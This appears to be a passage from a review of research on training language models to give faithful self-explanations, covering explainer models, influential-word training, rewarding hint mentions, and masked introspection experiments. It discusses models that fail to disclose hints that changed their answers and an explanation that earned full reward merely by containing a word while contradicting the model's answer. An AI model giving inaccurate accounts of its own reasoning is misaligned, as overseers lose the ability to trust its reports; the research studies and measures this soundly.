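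The counts in the paper's appendix are enough to check how far such knowledge goes. A simple rule could use only the type of token and the block of layers, and predict whichever outcome was more common in training. This rule would score about 82 out of 100 at predicting whether Llama's answer would change at all. The explainer scored lower, at 73.9 without the activations and 77.5 with them.

Even without the activations, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it with them, probably because it could predict its own answer to the prompt, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments. The same ability could account for much of Llama's score on removed hints. Removing the hint left Llama's answer unchanged in 63% of test questions, so Llama could have scored about as well by always giving its usual answer and saying "unchanged". But it was better than that rule at telling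 which answers would change, so it had also learned something about the hints.

Li and colleagues point out that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. They trained the explainer and left the target unchanged, so the two were different models by the end. They consider it more useful to explain the original model than to require that the two be identical. A developer could use the original and keep the explainer as a tool for examining it. But if the developer released the explainer instead, its descriptions might not be true of the explainer itself.

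### Training on the most influential word

Measuring behaviour is simpler than measuring activations, and it works on a model whose internals nobody understands. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, looked for the word in a text that most affected a model's classification of it. They replaced each word w in turn with a blank and calculated its influence,

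I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w),

where x is the text and ŷ is the model's original classification. Suppose a model gives "I hate waking up early" a 95% chance of being negative. If this falls to 55% without "hate" and to 90% without "early", "hate" has an influence of 0.40 and "early" 0.05. The training answer to "which word mattered most?" is therefore "hate".

The researchers used this word to make explanations in three styles. The model could name the word, repeat the sentence with the word blanked out, or replace it with a word that should reverse the classification, as in "I love waking up early". They trained two versions of Tulu 2, a family of chat models built on Llama 2, separately on each style. To test an explanation, they edited the text as it indicated and checked whether the model's classification changed. For the sentiment of social media posts, the share of explanations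 that passed was:

| Style of explanation | 7-billion model, before → after | 13-billion model, before → after | Training answers for the 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the word | 12.0% → 30.0% | 14.0% → 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Blanks it out | 10.2% → 27.1% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Replaces it | 17.3% → 24.1% | 30.3% → 59.5% | 43.5% |

The scores look low partly because many posts have no single word whose removal changes the classification. Since there are only two classes, if removing any single word can change the classification, removing the most influential one will. The 30.4% is therefore about the highest score possible for the first two styles, and the 13-billion model's 25.5% is close to it.

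The score rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons across both models, three styles and three classification tasks. It fell in the other three, for instance from 24.8% to 19.9% when the smaller model named the word that decided the topic of a news headline. Training the models on correct classifications instead did not produce similar gains, so practising the task does not alone explain the improvement.

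The training carried over between styles. A model trained only to name the important word also became better at blanking it out and at rewriting the sentence to reverse its own classification. These answers look different, so the model had learned more than a format. Transfer to other tasks was less consistent. After learning to name words in the sentiment task, the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 4.4 points on news topics. The other two styles did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

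But Doi and colleagues used blanking to choose the training answers and again to test two of the three styles. A model could do well by learning which words usually matter for a classification. Anyone can guess that "hate" makes a sentence negative, and another model trained on the same answers might have guessed just as well. The researchers did not compare the model with another one trained this way, so the results show more accurate explanations but not privileged access. A one-word explanation also identifies part of the input that mattered without describing what the model did with it.

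### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Cheah and colleagues let the model write its explanation freely and rewarded it for mentioning an influence when there was one. They inserted a random word (such as "secretly") or an opinion (such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C) into a question and compared the model's answers with and without it. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the usual test of whether models disclose hints, this also penalises a model that always reports an influence.

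They measured success by the correlation between influence and mention across many questions. Suppose an insertion changes the answer in 500 of 1,000 cases. If the explanation mentions it in 400 of those cases and in 100 of the others, the correlation is

(400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / (500 × 500) = 0.6.

A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets no credit on this measure. The correlations were:

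| Insertion | Model | Same datasets, before → after | New datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains were large on held-out questions from the datasets used in training. On new datasets, they nearly vanished for random words and varied greatly between models for opinions. Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to the other. In their discussion, the researchers highlight a correlation of 0.178 for Llama when trained on random words and tested on opinions. But their results table lists that figure for training on opinions and testing on random words, and only 0.057 for the reverse.

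The researchers detected mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, which doesn't show that the explanation gave the word as a reason. In one of their examples, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the insertion produced an answer option containing the phrase "an tutorially organized fashion". This made the model switch its answer to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would carry on without worrying whether the directions were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the model's answer and doesn't state that the odd word made a difference, but it received the full reward because it contained the word.

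### Why the right answers go out of date

Whether "the teacher's opinion changed my answer" is true depends on the model and the stage of its training, whereas an explanation of a maths proof can be right whoever wrote it. Suppose a model answers B without the teacher's opinion and C with it. Training should then reward it for saying that the opinion changed its answer. A thousand steps later, training may have made the model less easily swayed, so that it answers B both times. The same statement would now be false, but training on a label prepared at the start would still reward it. For a different model that had never followed the teacher, the label would be wrong even at the start.

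Cheah and colleagues therefore argue that correct explanations can't be prepared once and reused, and that reinforcement learning suits the problem because it can compute rewards from the model's current behaviour. Their own experiment did not fully do this, because they used the original model to determine which insertions were influential and kept those labels throughout training. They acknowledge that the labels may have become outdated and that they did not measure how much the model's decisions had changed.

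This makes their scores harder to interpret. According to one passage, the final test used the trained model's new decisions. If so, part of the gain could come from the decisions moving closer to the old labels rather than from more accurate explanations. According to another passage, the test used the original model's decisions, in which case the scores measure how well the explanations fit the model as it was before training. Running each question with and without the insertion throughout training would solve the problem, but it takes more computation. Doi and colleagues also prepared their training answers in advance, but they took new measurements of the trained models when they tested them.

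### Masked introspection

The most reliable labels come from changes the experimenter makes to the model, because she knows what she changed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered parts of a model's computation while the model worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked it whether anything had changed. In matched "sham" runs, Ferrara asked the model the same questions about itself without altering anything.

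None of the eight open models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) could detect the difference. In the largest set of trials, with 11,216 pairs from two models, the reports scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5 7B always reported no change, while Mistral 7B nearly always reported one.

The activations did contain the information. A linear probe that Ferrara trained on them identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and at later layers it made no errors on 48 test cases. Qwen's stated confidence was also a weak signal, averaging 0.62 when Ferrara had altered the computation and 0.86 when he had not, though Qwen answered "no change" in both cases.

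Ferrara then fine-tuned Qwen on 800 examples, half with an alteration and half without, each labelled accordingly. In a new test, the trained model correctly identified all 100 alterations and all 100 shams. So a small number of measured labels was enough to connect the model's report to information it already had. The test alterations were random patterns the model had not seen, but they were of the same type and at the same layer as in training. The result doesn't show that the model would notice other changes, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that this sort of training can be narrow.

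The untrained models' failure is also limited in scope. Lederman and Mahowald's successful models were more than ten times as large, and most of Ferrara's alterations disrupted the computation without adding a concept that a model could name. Some models often failed to answer in the required format. Ferrara also planned to compare each alteration with a random one that disrupted the output equally, but achieved a close match for only one model. This would be a serious weakness if the models had succeeded, because they might have detected only general damage. It matters less here because none could distinguish alterations even from shams.

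### What can go wrong with measured labels

A label based on measurements of the model can still be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that had scored zero, and attributed only about 28% of the failures to clear mistakes by the explainer. In more than 40%, the reference description was vague or wrong. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its reference description was about technical terms in computing. The trained explainer correctly described the feature as marking comparisons and contrasts.

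This example shows that a model can do better than its labels. On a separate test of how well a description predicts where a feature is active, Llama's descriptions scored 45.1 and the reference descriptions 43.3. If errors in the labels are haphazard, the model can't predict them and may learn the correct pattern from the other labels. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn them. For example, the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku don't explain attention patterns, so a model trained on descriptions of those graphs would learn to leave attention out of its explanations.

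The model may also learn what a measuring tool usually shows, without using the state that the tool measured. Testing with the same tool can't reveal this. A better test would use a different kind of measurement from the one used in training, with different weaknesses. For instance, Doi and colleagues could have replaced the word with a neutral one in the test instead of a blank, because a blank is unusual input for a model.

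Success on measured questions may not extend to other questions. Li and colleagues trained the explainer on individual features and also tested it on whole activations, which combine many features. It scored 49.7 on the test of how well descriptions predict activity, compared with 43.3 for the untrained model. This shows some transfer, but both tasks involve describing what a single vector represents. Users usually want to know how the model combined several steps to reach an answer, which neither task tests.

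To train Claude 3.5 Haiku to explain how it adds, developers would need measurements of how it had done many sums. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method takes too much work and fails too often to supply them easily. Even with enough examples, the model might learn to describe a size estimate and a last-digit lookup for every sum, just as it now describes carrying the 1. An experimenter could check for this by suppressing the last-digit pathway while the model adds and then asking how it got its answer. If it still described looking up the last digit, it would have learned only to repeat the researchers' explanation in place of the usual human one.
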